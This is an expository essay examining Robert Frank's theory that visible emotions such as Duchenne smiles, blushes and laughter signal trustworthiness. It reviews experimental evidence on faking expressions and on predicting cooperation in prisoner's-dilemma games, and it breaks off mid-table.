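In the example of the stranger on the train, 80% of trustworthy people and 40% of untrustworthy people had the stranger's warm manner. With that signal, in an evenly split population, 58% of cooperators would get a cooperating partner, compared with 42% of defectors. Cooperators would earn 2.3 on average and defectors 3.7. Whatever the mixture, cooperators are never more than about 17 points likelier than defectors to get a cooperating partner, so they always earn less. The warm manner was good enough evidence for you to go into business with the stranger, but it would not protect a population of trustworthy people from cheats.

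In *Altruists with Green Beards* (2005), the economists Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher report that participants in a prisoner's dilemma predicted each other's choices better than chance, yet selfish players earned more than players who cooperated if others did. In his reply, *Altruists with Green Beards: Still Kicking?*, Frank (2005) restated his rule that economists may credit people with tastes beyond self-interest only if they can plausibly show that those tastes do not hamper people in competing for resources. By that rule, predicting slightly better than chance is not enough.

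The philosopher David Gauthier had reached a similar idea in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) by considering which disposition a self-interested person would choose to have. A "straightforward maximizer" does whatever is best for him at each moment. A "constrained maximizer" keeps faith with people he takes to be constrained maximizers too, and cheats or avoids the rest. Constraint would clearly be worthwhile if everyone could see each other's dispositions perfectly, but foolish if nobody could see them at all. Gauthier thought people are translucent, meaning others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

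Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them misjudges a straightforward maximizer and gets cheated. With the restaurant payoffs, a constrained maximizer expects 2 + 2rp − 2(1 − r)q and a straightforward one expects 2 + 4rq. Constraint is the better disposition if

$$\frac{p}{q} > 1 + \frac{1}{r}$$

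Constrained agents must succeed with each other more than three times as often as cheats fool them if they are half the population, and slightly more than twice as often if they are nearly all of it. Gauthier's agents choose their disposition by reasoning, so it is unclear why they would stick to it when cheating becomes the better option. Frank answers that they would feel guilty if they cheated.

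### Is it still a prisoner's dilemma?

Some critics think the mathematics of such agents makes no sense. Players in a prisoner's dilemma cannot see each other's choices. Suppose instead that Ann will cooperate if and only if she sees that Bob will, and Bob will cooperate if and only if he sees that Ann will. They might both cooperate or both defect, and the description doesn't determine which. If Bob instead does the opposite of what he sees Ann will do, no pair of choices fits the description.

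The game theorist Ken Binmore attacked Gauthier's constrained maximization in 1994. In *Emotions as strategic signals* (2004), Don Ross and Paul Dumouchel endorse his criticism and argue that it also applies to Frank, whose theory they consider a version of Gauthier's. They still think Frank noticed something real. They argue that emotions are social signals, not inner states, and that their meaning depends on culturally evolved conventions. People use these signals to settle which game they are playing. On this view, emotions can serve as commitment devices in an assurance game, where each player does best to cooperate if the other does, but not in a prisoner's dilemma.

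Frank could accept part of this. The game between two people who feel guilt worth 3 is an assurance game once their feelings are included, even though it remains a prisoner's dilemma in money. His evolutionary model also avoids the puzzle about Ann and Bob, because each person in it is either a cooperator or a defector and doesn't choose what to do in response to the other. It is harder to see how he could give up inner states. The kidnapper needs something to restrain his victim when she is alone with a detective, and a convention about the meaning of a tearful face will not do that unless she is motivated to follow it.

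*The Evolution of Morality and the Role of Commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) avoids much of this dispute by studying games in which people move one after the other. In its version of the trust game, you can keep 3 euros or hand them to a stranger. If you hand them over, they become 6, and he can return 0, 2, 4 or 6. A selfish stranger would return nothing, so you keep your 3 euros and he gets nothing. If you know that he would feel too bad to return less than 4, you hand the money over, and you end up with 4 and he with 2. He gives up 4 euros by returning them, but because you knew he would, he ends up 2 euros better off than a stranger you expected to be selfish.

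Anger works in a similar way in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide 4 euros and the other accepts or refuses, with both getting nothing after a refusal. Someone who accepts anything better than nothing can expect an offer of 1 at most, while someone known to refuse less than 2 will be offered 2. The angry player gets a bigger share, but the total doesn't grow, and Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that commitments that harm the common good can evolve too. They also note that when people can choose their partners, they would seek out a stranger with a conscience but avoid one who refuses offers. So a reputation for a bad temper seems most useful with people who can't walk away.

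In experiments, people reject unfair offers and return money that others have entrusted to them. Akdeniz and van Veelen take this as evidence that evolution somehow made commitment possible. They concede that a mutant who only seemed committed would have an advantage if detection were imperfect, but they propose to set this problem of mimics aside for now. The experiments show that many people keep faith when it costs them money, as the theory predicts. The theory also requires that others could have identified those people beforehand, and the experiments don't show that.

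### Can the blush come apart from the conscience?

Biologists have an older version of the worry about mimics. In 1964 W. D. Hamilton imagined a gene that gave its carriers a visible feature, the ability to notice it in others and a tendency to help those who had it. Richard Dawkins later used a green beard as the example of such a feature. The arrangement is fragile because a mutant that has the beard but doesn't help others still receives help, so its descendants take over.

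The evolutionary biologists Andy Gardner and Stuart West argue that Frank's model depends on a green beard, a visible sign by which honest people recognise each other. The model includes honest people who show the sign and cheats who don't, but it leaves out cheats who show it, and these would win if they were included. Frank thought that cheats would find it difficult to evolve the complicated outward signs of an emotion from scratch. The philosophers Joseph Heath and Catherine Rioux reply that cheats could more easily evolve from honest people, who already have the signs, by losing the honesty.

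Defenders of Frank have an answer, known as the red-beard explanation. Their claim is that evolution acted on the emotion, and that the emotion causes both the behaviour and the sign:

$$\text{keeping faith} \;\leftarrow\; \text{sympathy} \;\rightarrow\; \text{visible sign}$$

If a mutation can stop someone keeping faith only by weakening his sympathy, it will also weaken the visible sign of that sympathy, and others will notice. The sign would then be an index of the feeling. A mutation that removed both the feeling and its sign would not spread, since people without the emotion would miss out on the partners it attracts.

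This works only if nothing can stop the feeling from guiding the conduct. Suppose a mutation leaves a man's sympathy alone but makes him greedier. He feels sorry for you, it shows on his face, and he takes your money anyway. A mutation might also change the face without changing the feeling. Supporters of the red-beard explanation reply that evolution usually modifies what is already there, so the systems that produce the feeling and the expression probably share parts and would be hard to change separately. That may well be true, but it still allows some exceptions, and a population of cooperators can survive only so many. The reply also concerns only genes, and the man on the train needs no mutation if he can learn to look sympathetic. This troubles Collins too, since many psychopaths manage to appear trustworthy.

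### Is reputation enough?

People may instead keep faith mainly because they will meet again, or because others will hear about it. If you stop cooperating for good with anyone who cheats you, then in the restaurant game cheating gains your partner 2 today but loses him 2 in every later venture he would have had with you. If he expects at least one later venture on average, he has no selfish reason to cheat, even without a conscience. Collins suggests that cheats may fail to multiply because people find them out too often, in which case reputation would matter more than emotional signals. He adds that people adjust to their chances of being caught, and that people with higher IQs are more trustworthy, though he doubts that they are more emotional.

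Akdeniz and van Veelen agree that repetition matters, but they doubt that it fully explains cooperation, because people also cooperate in one-off games. The rarity of one-off encounters in our ancestors' time doesn't easily explain this, because someone who cheated at the first meeting and cooperated only if there was a second could easily have exploited people who treated all encounters alike. People in experiments also distinguish quite accurately between games that are likely to continue and games that aren't. And even a long friendship may offer few repetitions of the choice that matters, because friends who see each other every week may get a serious chance to betray each other only once in many years.

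Frank thought that emotions such as guilt first helped people to resist impulses they would later regret. Suppose that cheating would gain someone 10 today but damage his reputation and lose him 15 in business next year. If he is impatient and counts next year's losses at half their value, the loss feels like 7.5, and he cheats. If he also felt immediate guilt equivalent to a loss of 4, the gain would feel like only 6, so he would not cheat and would be better off in the long run. This would explain how consciences became common enough to be worth looking for. In the example of the open manner, cooperators die out if they start below about 6% of the population, because too many of the people who share their manner are mimics. If guilt was already useful for protecting a reputation, it could have spread beyond 6% of the population before anyone could recognise it. According to Frank, observers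 then learned to associate the outward signs with the feeling, and natural selection refined the signs for communication.

The two explanations lead to different conclusions about the man on the train, who will get off at the next station and never meet anyone you know. If people keep faith only to protect their reputations, he has no reason to repay your loan, however kind he seems. If Frank is right, his apparent kindness may still be some evidence that he will repay it, provided that a man who didn't care would have trouble seeming as kind.

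## How hard is it to fake a warm expression?

Frank's theory requires that feelings keep people faithful and that others can see those feelings. The man on the train has good reason to fake a fondness for you, so it matters which expressions he can fake. Psychologists have studied smiles most closely, and for years many of them believed they could spot a false smile by looking at a muscle beside the eye.

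### The muscle beside the eye

A Duchenne smile raises both the lip corners and the cheeks, using two muscles. The zygomatic major runs from the cheekbone to the corner of the mouth and pulls the lip corner up and outwards. The orbicularis oculi surrounds the eye. Its inner part tightens the eyelids, and its outer part lifts the cheek, narrows the eye and wrinkles the skin into crow's feet. Researchers record these movements with the Facial Action Coding System, a manual that Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. The lip movement is action unit 12 and the cheek movement is action unit 6, and trained coders grade the strength of each from a trace to a maximum.

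The French physician Guillaume Duchenne, who used electric currents to contract facial muscles one at a time, reported in 1862 that the muscle around the eye contracts when people smile from enjoyment but not when they pose. Charles Darwin showed two of Duchenne's photographs to other people, and almost everyone could pick out the true smile, although Darwin found it hard to say what the difference was. Ekman and Friesen revived the idea in 1982 and narrowed it to the outer part of the muscle, because most people can tighten the inner part deliberately.

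Frank, Ekman and Friesen (1993), in *Behavioral Markers and Recognizability of the Smile of Enjoyment*, attributed the difference to the brain: posed movements start in the motor strip of the cortex, while emotional ones start in deeper regions and reach the face by another route. (Mark Frank, the psychologist, is not the economist Robert Frank.) Neurologists had seen patients who could not smile evenly on request after a stroke but smiled evenly at a joke, and other patients with the opposite problem. Such cases are good evidence for two routes, but they don't show that the voluntary route can't reach the muscle beside the eye, as it would have to be if people couldn't fake a Duchenne smile.

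In two experiments that Frank and colleagues drew on, a hidden camera recorded people watching pleasant films. Those who showed more Duchenne smiles reported more enjoyment, but the total number of smiles was unrelated to enjoyment.

### Raising your cheeks on purpose

Early estimates were that only 10 to 20% of people could raise their cheeks at will. If every felt smile had raised cheeks and only one posed smile in five did, raised cheeks would have a likelihood ratio of 5, which is much better evidence than the warm manner in the earlier example. But *Analysis of eye movements in the judgment of enjoyment and non-enjoyment smiles* (Perron and Roy-Charland, 2013) reports that 60% of adults could do it when Pierre Gosselin and colleagues tested them in 2010. If 60% of posed smiles had raised cheeks, the ratio would fall to 1.7.

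Gosselin's participants had to move one muscle at a time, and many found this difficult. Some who were trying only to pull up their lip corners also raised their cheeks, and this happened more often the harder they pulled. That probably matters more to someone faking a smile than either percentage does, because a big enough smile may well raise their cheeks without their having to move the cheek muscle by itself.

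*Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?* (Krumhuber and Manstead, 2009) reports on 32 people who either smiled spontaneously at amusing material or posed a smile. Crow's feet, the eye marker of a Duchenne smile, appeared in about 70% of the spontaneous smiles and 83% of the posed ones. The likelihood ratio of spontaneous to posed is 0.84, so crow's feet would be very slight evidence that a smile was posed.

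Sarah Gunnery, Judith Hall and Mollie Ruben asked 96 students to act out scenes in which they were pleased, such as getting a good exam grade, and scenes in which they had to pretend to be, such as receiving a present they disliked. Jarrett (2012), in *Most people can fake a genuine "Duchenne" smile*, reports that 31% of the smiles in the pleased scenes were Duchenne smiles, compared with 24% in the pretending scenes, although nobody had told the students to use their eyes. When the students had to copy a Duchenne smile from a photograph, 71% succeeded, about as many as the 69% who managed to copy a non-Duchenne smile.

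Jarrett points out that the students were acting throughout and may have felt perfectly cheerful. Gunnery and Hall (2014), in *The Duchenne Smile and Persuasion*, partly addressed this weakness by giving 78 students sweetened cranberry juice, which they rated 7.0 out of 9 for pleasantness, and unsweetened juice, which they rated 2.1. After some sips, the students had to smile at a camera and say that the juice was really good. They felt less happy when recommending the unsweetened juice, but the proportion of Duchenne smiles was not reliably lower.

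Two hundred other students watched the recordings and guessed how pleasant the juice was. The recorded students who had produced Duchenne smiles in a separate acting task were more persuasive. But with the sour juice, their advantage did not come from smiling that way while they recommended it, so they were presumably good at seeming pleased in other ways too. A sip of sour juice is only mildly unpleasant, so the experiment doesn't show how well people can smile through grief or fear.

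Gunnery and Hall also point out that a deliberate smile need not be deceptive. Someone anxious about being late for an appointment may run into a friend and pose a smile to show him that she really is glad to see him. Conversely, the man on the train may enjoy your company and feel every smile, and still keep your money.

### Is the marker just a sign of a bigger smile?

Krumhuber and Manstead found that Duchenne smiles were also much stronger at the mouth, averaging 3.11 on a five-point scale compared with 0.97 for other smiles. They suggested that the raised cheeks that mark a Duchenne smile might be a side effect of smiling hard. A strong smile is some evidence of amusement, so anything that tends to accompany strong smiles will also look like evidence of amusement.

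Girard, Shandar and colleagues (2019), in *Reconsidering the Duchenne Smile*, tested this with 751 smiles from 136 people. The participants listened to a joke, loudly sang a rhyming song they improvised, sat near a dartboard while someone threw darts at it, and held a hand in ice water. After each task they rated how happy, joyful or amused they had felt. People smiled during all four tasks, so the study could compare smiles of amusement with smiles of embarrassment, fear and pain.

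On its own, cheek raising predicted amusement modestly. A smile one standard deviation higher in cheek raising went with 0.22 standard deviations more amusement. When the analysis also included the strength of the mouth movement, that figure fell 64%, to 0.08, while the figure for the mouth movement was 0.25. Amusement also predicted how far people raised their cheeks, but 79% of that effect disappeared when the analysis included the strength of the smile.

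One result favours the older view. Among strong smiles, those with more cheek raising went with more amusement, though among weak smiles cheek raising made no difference. But the mouth and cheek muscles and the person's sex together explained only about 30% of the variation in amusement.

In a longer paper of the same name, Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2021) asked other people to judge videos of these smiles. Cheek raising gave some information about what the smiling person had felt, but that information depended heavily on the situation and was already available from other features of the smile. Cheek raising gave more information about what observers thought the person felt. People therefore seem to trust it more than they should, which helps anyone who has learned to produce it.

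The marker still has defenders. Corcoran, a psychologist who co-wrote a 2021 article on Duchenne smiles as honest signals of lasting good mood, thinks that such a smile probably conveys real joy and may identify a person worth cooperating with. A published reply, *More What Duchenne Smiles Do, Less What They Express*, reexamined the studies behind the article and found them mostly inconclusive or irrelevant. According to the reply, no single study shows that Duchenne smiles signal only felt pleasure. The marker could be useful without meeting that standard, but it would have to be more common in felt smiles than in faked ones, and in *Can Duchenne smiles be feigned?* it wasn't. It also didn't reliably distinguish the different kinds of smile in *No smile like another*, a study with 80 video clips of people who were amused, posing, or listening to an unfair accusation against them.

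### Timing, smoothness and symmetry

If the brain produces posed and felt smiles through different pathways, the two might move differently even when they use the same muscles. Ekman and Friesen predicted such differences in 1982. They expected a smile of enjoyment to last between half a second and four seconds, to be smooth and symmetrical, and to peak around the eyes and the mouth at the same moment.

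Frank and colleagues compared two smiles from each of 44 women, one with the eye marker (a Duchenne smile) and one without. The two kinds did not differ reliably in average length, but the Duchenne smiles varied less. Among women talking to an interviewer, the variance in length was 2.04 for Duchenne smiles and 7.56 for the others. Longer Duchenne smiles took longer to form, stayed longer at their peak and took longer to fade, while the length of the other smiles depended only on how long the woman held the peak.

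Researchers have since used larger samples and automatic tracking to compare smiles without relying on the eye marker to decide which ones are genuine. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles*, used a database of 1,240 videos in which people either watched funny clips or posed the most realistic smile they could. They compared both kinds of smile in about 300 people. Genuine smiles lasted 5.0 seconds on average and posed ones 3.1. The lip corners also rose more slowly in genuine smiles, taking 0.9 seconds to reach the peak instead of 0.6. Schmidt, Bhattacharya and Denlinger (2009), in *Comparison of deliberate and spontaneous facial movement in smiles and eyebrow raises*, had also found that deliberate smiles start faster.

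Guo and colleagues offer two explanations for why people asked to smile naturally stop too soon. They may have the wrong idea of how long a real smile lasts, or they may be unable to hold the muscles in place without feeling an emotion. If they only have the wrong idea, people could learn to smile more slowly, and timing would lose its value as a marker of real smiles as that knowledge spread. If they can't hold the muscles, timing would be much closer to an index of feeling. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

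Symmetry is a less promising cue. In early work by Ekman and colleagues, 96% of smiles at an amusing film were symmetrical, but so were about three quarters of deliberate smiles. On those figures, a lopsided smile would be good evidence of posing, but a symmetrical one would be only weak evidence of a genuine smile. Other researchers have found asymmetry in as many as 83% of posed smiles, while Schmidt's group found no difference in symmetry between posed and spontaneous smiles. Guo and colleagues found that the two lip corners moved slightly less in step in genuine smiles than in posed ones, although they conclude the opposite in their discussion.

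### How well do people spot a posed smile?

Frank and colleagues showed silent clips of the same women to 80 students at Cornell University. Half of the students saw one smile from each woman and judged whether it expressed enjoyment. They were right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other half saw two smiles from each woman and chose the one that expressed enjoyment. They were right 74% of the time. Darwin's acquaintances had the easier kind of test, because they compared two photographs. A relative whose polite smile you have seen at many family dinners is also easier to judge than a stranger.

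In this study, though, a smile counted as one of enjoyment because it had the eye marker. The percentages therefore measure how often the students agreed with the marker. If the marker is a poor guide to feeling, a student could have judged a woman's mood correctly and still been marked wrong.

Ruan, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Focusing on Mouth Movement to Improve Genuine Smile Recognition*, avoided the problem by using clips from the database of funny videos and posed smiles. Sixty-eight Chinese students judged 40 clips without help and were right 66% of the time. The researchers then told half of them to look for contraction around the eyes, and the other half that genuine smiles take longer to form at the mouth, last longer and fade more slowly. On 40 new clips, the students told about the eyes were right 61% of the time, and those told about the mouth 78%.

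The table gives these results as likelihood ratios for the verdict "that smile was felt", assuming people mistake posed smiles for felt ones as often as they mistake felt smiles for posed ones.

| What people judged | Correct | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| One smile, no instructions (United States) | 56% | 1.3 |
| Two smiles from the same woman (United States) | 74% | 2.8 |
| One smile, no instructions (China) | 66% | 1.9 |
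| One smile, told to watch the eyes (China) | 61% | 1.5 |
| One smile, told to watch the mouth (China) | 78% | 3.6 |

The advice about the mouth came from earlier research on the same database, so the students learned a rule that was bound to fit those clips. It might work less well on other smiles. In the solitary part of Frank and colleagues' experiment, for example, smiles without the eye marker lasted longer on average than those with it, though not reliably so.

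Watching the eyes could have worked in the Chinese experiment. Ruan and colleagues coded the clips afterwards and found the marker in 37 of the 40 genuine smiles and 7 of the 40 posed ones, a likelihood ratio of 5.3. Someone who could see it perfectly would have scored about 88%, but the students apparently couldn't see it well enough. The ratio was below 1 in Krumhuber and Manstead's experiment, so the marker's usefulness seems to depend on who is posing, how hard they try and what they have been asked to do, things you will rarely know about a stranger.

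Perron and Roy-Charland put people's typical success in telling genuine smiles from fake ones at 55 to 70%, with individual scores ranging from about 30% to 100%. They tracked the eye movements of 32 students to see whether people misjudge smiles because they look in the wrong place. The students spent no more time looking at the eyes or the mouth for one kind of smile than for another. They often judged lopsided smiles as genuinely happy, even though they glanced back and forth between the two sides of the face.

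### Do hidden feelings leak out?

Ekman and Friesen had proposed a broader idea in their 1969 paper *Nonverbal Leakage and Clues to Deception*. Leakage is the involuntary display of a state that the sender is hiding or has not chosen to show. They reasoned that people learn to control whatever others watch and comment on. The face can express the most and gets the most reaction, so a liar controls it more carefully than his feet, which people rarely mention. Ekman and Friesen therefore expected the legs and feet to leak most and the face least, apart from expressions too brief for the liar to suppress.

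According to *Nonverbal Behavior and Self Presentation* (1992), a review of the research, people nearly always exert some control over their nonverbal behaviour in company, though not always consciously or successfully. The question is how often their failures are visible.

Bella DePaulo and colleagues' *Cues to Deception* (2003) combined 1,338 estimates for 158 possible signs of lying. Most of the signs had little or no connection with lying. Liars looked people in the eye about as much as truth-tellers did, and their feet and legs barely differed, though the leakage hypothesis predicted the most leakage there. Liars gave somewhat fewer details, told less plausible stories and sounded a little tenser. Across all the signs, the typical difference was a tenth of a standard deviation, so if you picked one liar and one truth-teller at random and bet that the liar would show more of such a sign,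 you would win about 53% of the time.

Most of these lies were trivial ones told in laboratories, and the signs were clearer when people had a strong motive to succeed or were hiding a wrong they had done. In 2012, Leanne ten Brinke and Stephen Porter studied much more serious lies, using television footage of 78 people pleading for the return of a missing relative. Courts later convicted about half of them of killing that relative. The killers often failed to look convincingly sad, and traces of happiness showed on their faces. This supports the leakage hypothesis, but coders found the differences by examining almost 75,000 frames of video one at a time, which nobody can do in conversation.

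Ordinary observers do much worse. Charles Bond and DePaulo combined 206 studies in 2006, with more than 24,000 people judging whether others were lying. They were right 54% of the time. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies, so they were only 1.15 times as likely to believe a true statement as a lie. In the restaurant example, you thought there was a 60% chance that the stranger would keep faith. If he promises to and you judge that he means it, your estimate should rise to about 63%, which is still below the 67.5% you would need for going into business with him to make sense.

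One reason may be that a liar has nothing to leak unless he is hiding a strong feeling. The killer on television had to hide relief or guilt while imitating grief. A man who doesn't care about you has much less to hide, since indifference has no particular expression. He may be nervous about being found out, but an honest borrower may be just as nervous that you won't believe him.

### Blushes, tears, laughter and the voice

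Some expressions are harder to fake than a smile because they don't depend on muscles that people can move at will. A blush happens when blood vessels in the face widen, and Darwin observed that no physical act can cause it, only something that affects the mind. A blush is therefore a much better candidate for an index than a raised cheek.

People treat a blush as evidence that someone can be trusted. In a 2011 study by Corine Dijk and colleagues, participants played a prisoner's dilemma against a computer-controlled opponent who cheated them, then saw a photograph of the opponent with or without a blush. In a later game, participants trusted the blushing opponent with more money. However, people also blush when they are praised, stared at or falsely accused. A blush shows that a person minds what others think of him, which makes him somewhat less likely to cheat if others will hear about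 it. It doesn't express goodwill, and it often comes only after the person has done harm.

Tears are also hard to command directly, but an actor can cry by thinking about the death of his dog. His sadness and tears are real, but they have nothing to do with the character he is mourning on stage. A borrower could likewise smile at you warmly by thinking about his daughter. No test of whether an expression is felt would catch him, because he does feel warmth, but for his daughter rather than for you.

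People can laugh on purpose, but deliberate laughs sound different from spontaneous ones. Gregory Bryant and Athena Aktipis (2014) played listeners slowed-down recordings of both. Listeners could tell that the deliberate laughs were human, but they had trouble telling the spontaneous ones from animal calls. This suggests that spontaneous laughter comes from an older vocal system than speech does. In a later study by Bryant and colleagues, 884 listeners in 21 societies tried to tell the two kinds apart at normal speed, and the average success rate in each society was between 56 and 69%. Although the two kinds of laugh seem to have different origins, listeners did only about as well as people do at telling spontaneous smiles from deliberate ones.

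Voices rise slightly in pitch when people lie, according to *Cues to Deception*, and Bond and DePaulo found that people judge lies better when they can hear the speaker than when they can only see them. Part of that advantage must come from the words, since a liar has to invent a coherent story. The advantage is probably smaller for detecting pretended affection, which may involve no story.

### What if faces don't report feelings?

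The psychologist Alan Fridlund argued in *Human Facial Expression* (1994) that facial displays evolved to influence other people, and that they indicate what someone is inclined to do next in an encounter. On his view, a smile means something like "let's be friends" or "I won't hurt you", and an angry face means "back off". The person making the face may or may not feel happy or angry at the time.

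In one of his experiments, from 1991, people watched a pleasant film while electrodes recorded activity in the smiling muscle. Some watched alone, some believed that a friend was watching the same film in another room, and some sat with the friend. They smiled more when the situation was more social, even if the friend was not in the room, and this did not depend on how happy they said they felt. Robert Kraut and Robert Johnston had similarly found in 1979 that bowlers seldom smiled while they faced the pins, even after a good roll, but often smiled once they turned round to their friends.

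Frank and colleagues thought their results contradicted such views, because women who watched films alone in a darkened room still produced Duchenne smiles. Fridlund would answer that a person alone can have an audience in mind, and Frank and colleagues accept that someone who imagines company may smile socially. The idea of an imagined audience is hard to refute if researchers can invoke it whenever anyone smiles alone, but Fridlund's experiment varied who people thought was watching, and their smiles changed.

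If Fridlund is right, a smile is closer to a statement of intent than to a symptom of feeling. You wanted to know what the man on the train intends, but he can lie about that with his face as easily as with words. Fridlund expected observers to become more wary as false displays became more common, and a smile that misled people too often would stop influencing them. So the man's smile can help him get the loan only as long as enough other people who smile like that pay their debts.

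## Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank's theory requires only that people who spend some time together can guess better than chance who will cooperate, not that any one muscle is hard to fake. In 1993, Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can do this.

### Half an hour with two strangers

They recruited 99 strangers and put them in groups of three. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. Members could promise to cooperate, but nobody could enforce a promise. Each person then played once with each of the other two, predicted what each would do, and rated his confidence from 50 to 100. The payoffs in dollars were half those in the restaurant game, so cheating a cooperator brought $3 and mutual cooperation brought each player $2.

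The 198 predictions were right more often than chance would explain. Chance accuracy depends on how many players cooperate and how often people guess that they will. If three quarters of players cooperate, someone who always guesses "cooperate" will be right 75% of the time without any insight into anyone. Researchers therefore compare the number of correct guesses with the number they would expect if people made the same mix of guesses but assigned them to players at random.

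The experiment was also a harder test of its participants' judgment than most research on first impressions. Psychologists often count an impression as accurate if it agrees with the person's self-description or with other observers' impressions. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, point out that neither measure shows whether people can predict what someone will do. In this experiment, anyone who meant to cheat had half an hour to seem trustworthy and, like the man on the train, a reason to try.

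### Six experiments together

Sparks and colleagues ran three similar experiments with Canadian students and measured accuracy with an odds ratio. If players expect cooperation from 75 out of 100 cooperators (odds of 3 to 1) and from 60 out of 100 defectors (odds of 1.5 to 1), the odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means that players expected cooperation from defectors as often as from cooperators.

Their first experiment found no evidence that people could predict who would cooperate, with an odds ratio of 0.90. They wondered whether small differences in method explained this, so they followed the 1993 procedure more closely in the second and got 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 4.64. The third, in which players would learn what their partners had chosen, gave 4.00. They also reanalysed a German experiment that Jeannette Brosig published in 2002, in which pairs talked for ten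 minutes, and got 2.58.

When they combined these four with the 1993 experiment and one that Lawrence Reed and colleagues published in 2012, they got 2.19, with an interval from 1.34 to 3.57. So people can probably predict each other's choices a little. But the six results differ more than chance would produce, so their average is a poor guide to what would happen in any particular conversation.

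Sparks and colleagues left out players who had announced that they would defect. These players' partners believed them and were right every time. We would expect this from cheap talk theory, because a player who means to cheat gains nothing by saying so. The remaining players all claimed that they would cooperate or left the matter open, and their partners tended to trust them too much.

### Ten minutes of small talk

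In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers*, Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013) invited 105 American students to a study of small talk and filmed them talking for ten minutes in groups of three strangers of the same sex. They told the students about the game only after the conversation. Each student received $3 for each of the other two, and could either keep it or give it to that person, who would receive double. Each student then guessed what the others had done and earned $1 for every correct guess.

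The students cooperated in 136 of 206 choices, or 66%. Their partners guessed 109 of the 206 correctly, when chance would have given about 108. If they had always guessed that their partner would cooperate, they would have been right 136 times.

Most of the students seem to have based their guesses on their own choices. In 177 of 204 cases, a student expected the other person to do what he had done towards that person, whether that was transferring the money or keeping it. The students chose before they guessed, and one who had just kept his $3 may have found it comfortable to think that the other person had done the same.

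Manson and colleagues also think the students had wrong ideas about what a defector is like. In one of four analyses, the students were more likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a questionnaire about callousness and manipulation. The pattern was not reliable in the other three, but it is what we would expect if some mimics are charming. People can also have wrong ideas about whole groups. Orbell, Dawes and Schwartz-Shea (1994) found that both men and women expected women in general to cooperate more, but men and women in the experiment cooperated at similar rates.

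Other students watched the films. Seventy of them did not know about the game while they watched, and they guessed 228 of 409 choices correctly, compared with 210 expected by chance. The difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance, and it came entirely from students judging the opposite sex, which the researchers had not predicted. Another 35 students knew they would have to guess who cooperated, and they did no better than chance. If eavesdroppers judge people slightly better than the people in the conversation do, one reason may be that they don't have to think about the impression they are making.

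The films also allowed a test of four gestures. David DeSteno and colleagues had reported in 2012 that strangers who more often crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands and faces went on to share less money. In a second experiment, people expected a humanoid robot to share less when its operators had it make these gestures rather than others. In the small-talk experiment, students who cheated both partners scored 5.1 on average for the four gestures and students who cooperated with both scored 4.7, a tiny difference compared with the variation within each group. None of the people guessing who would cooperate seemed to use the gestures either.

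DeSteno's participants talked in pairs, whereas a student in a group of three may lean away from one person and towards another. But DeSteno's team also chose the four gestures out of twelve because they fitted the results, and patterns found that way often don't appear in new data.

### What were the successful guessers reading?

The players in the 1993 study knew that a game was coming. This gave defectors a reason to disguise themselves, which should have made them harder to spot. But it also let players discuss the game beforehand, so defectors' partners could listen for hesitations and evasions. Manson and colleagues say that when players can have this kind of discussion, detecting defectors becomes a matter of detecting liars, which people do only slightly better than chance.

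The small-talk students had not formed a plan to cheat, so they had none to hide. But if cooperators have a lasting disposition that shows in their manner, it should have shown anyway. More than 90% of the students treated both partners alike, which suggests they did have such a disposition, but their partners couldn't see it. This failure counts against Frank's theory more than the successful experiments support it, because players in those experiments may have been judging a promise rather than character.

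Promises could help in another way. Fehr and Fischbacher argue in *Altruists with Green Beards* that choices are predictable because many people cooperate if they expect the other player to. If you know that your partner is one of these people, and you have just convinced him that you will cooperate, you can predict his choice from the conversation without having learned much about him as a person, since he might well have cheated someone he trusted less.

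Conversation length doesn't explain the differences well. Brosig's pairs did better than chance after ten minutes, while players in the first Canadian experiment did not after 25. Their groups had three or four members, the largest in the analysis, and Sparks and colleagues tentatively suggest that people learn less about each other in larger groups. The small-talk students also had only ten minutes to divide among three people. Someone who has talked to one person on a train for two hours has a better opportunity to judge them than any of these players had, though no experiment here tested a conversation that long.

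Foreknowledge can't be the whole explanation either. DeSteno's strangers did not know about the game in advance, yet they predicted each other's choices better after talking face to face than after chatting online. But his team didn't try to hide players' choices from their partners afterwards, and the choices were also open in the third Canadian experiment, which had the highest odds ratio of the three. Players in these experiments may partly have been detecting how much someone cared what his partner would think of him. That would help predict how a colleague will behave, but it would be less useful with a stranger you won't meet again.

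Even the other experiments may not have felt like single encounters to the people in them. Sparks and colleagues think that students who have just chatted with others from their university will suspect that their choices could matter later, whatever the experimenter has promised. So neither the students' cooperation nor correct predictions of it are clear evidence of conscience.

### How much should a good impression move you?

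The small-talk results can be turned into a likelihood ratio, which here means how many times more often people expect cooperation from a cooperator than from a defector. There were 136 cooperative choices and 70 defections. Let g be the proportion of guesses that said "cooperate". If people had handed out these guesses at random, the expected number of correct ones would have been

$$136g + 70(1-g) = 108.1$$

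which gives g = 0.577, or about 119 guesses of "cooperate". Now let a be the number of those guesses that were right. The other 119 − a were defectors whom someone trusted, so the guessers caught the remaining 70 − (119 − a) defectors. The total number of correct guesses was 109:

$$a + 70 - (119 - a) = 109, \quad \text{so} \quad a = 79$$

The students therefore expected cooperation from 79 of 136 cooperators, or 58.1%, and from 40 of 70 defectors, or 57.1%. The likelihood ratio is 58.1/57.1, or 1.02. If you thought a stranger had a 60% chance of cooperating, and he seemed cooperative after ten minutes of small talk, your estimate should still be about 60%.

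We can convert an odds ratio into a likelihood ratio if we know how often people trust defectors. For the table, we assume that this is always 57.1%, as in the small-talk experiment. With the combined odds ratio of 2.19, people would then trust 74.5% of cooperators, and the likelihood ratio would be 74.5/57.1, or 1.30.

| Experiment | Conversation | Did players know about the game? | Odds ratio | Likelihood ratio of a good impression | A 60% chance becomes |
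|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manson and colleagues | 10 minutes, groups of 3 | No | 1.04 | 1.02 | 60% |
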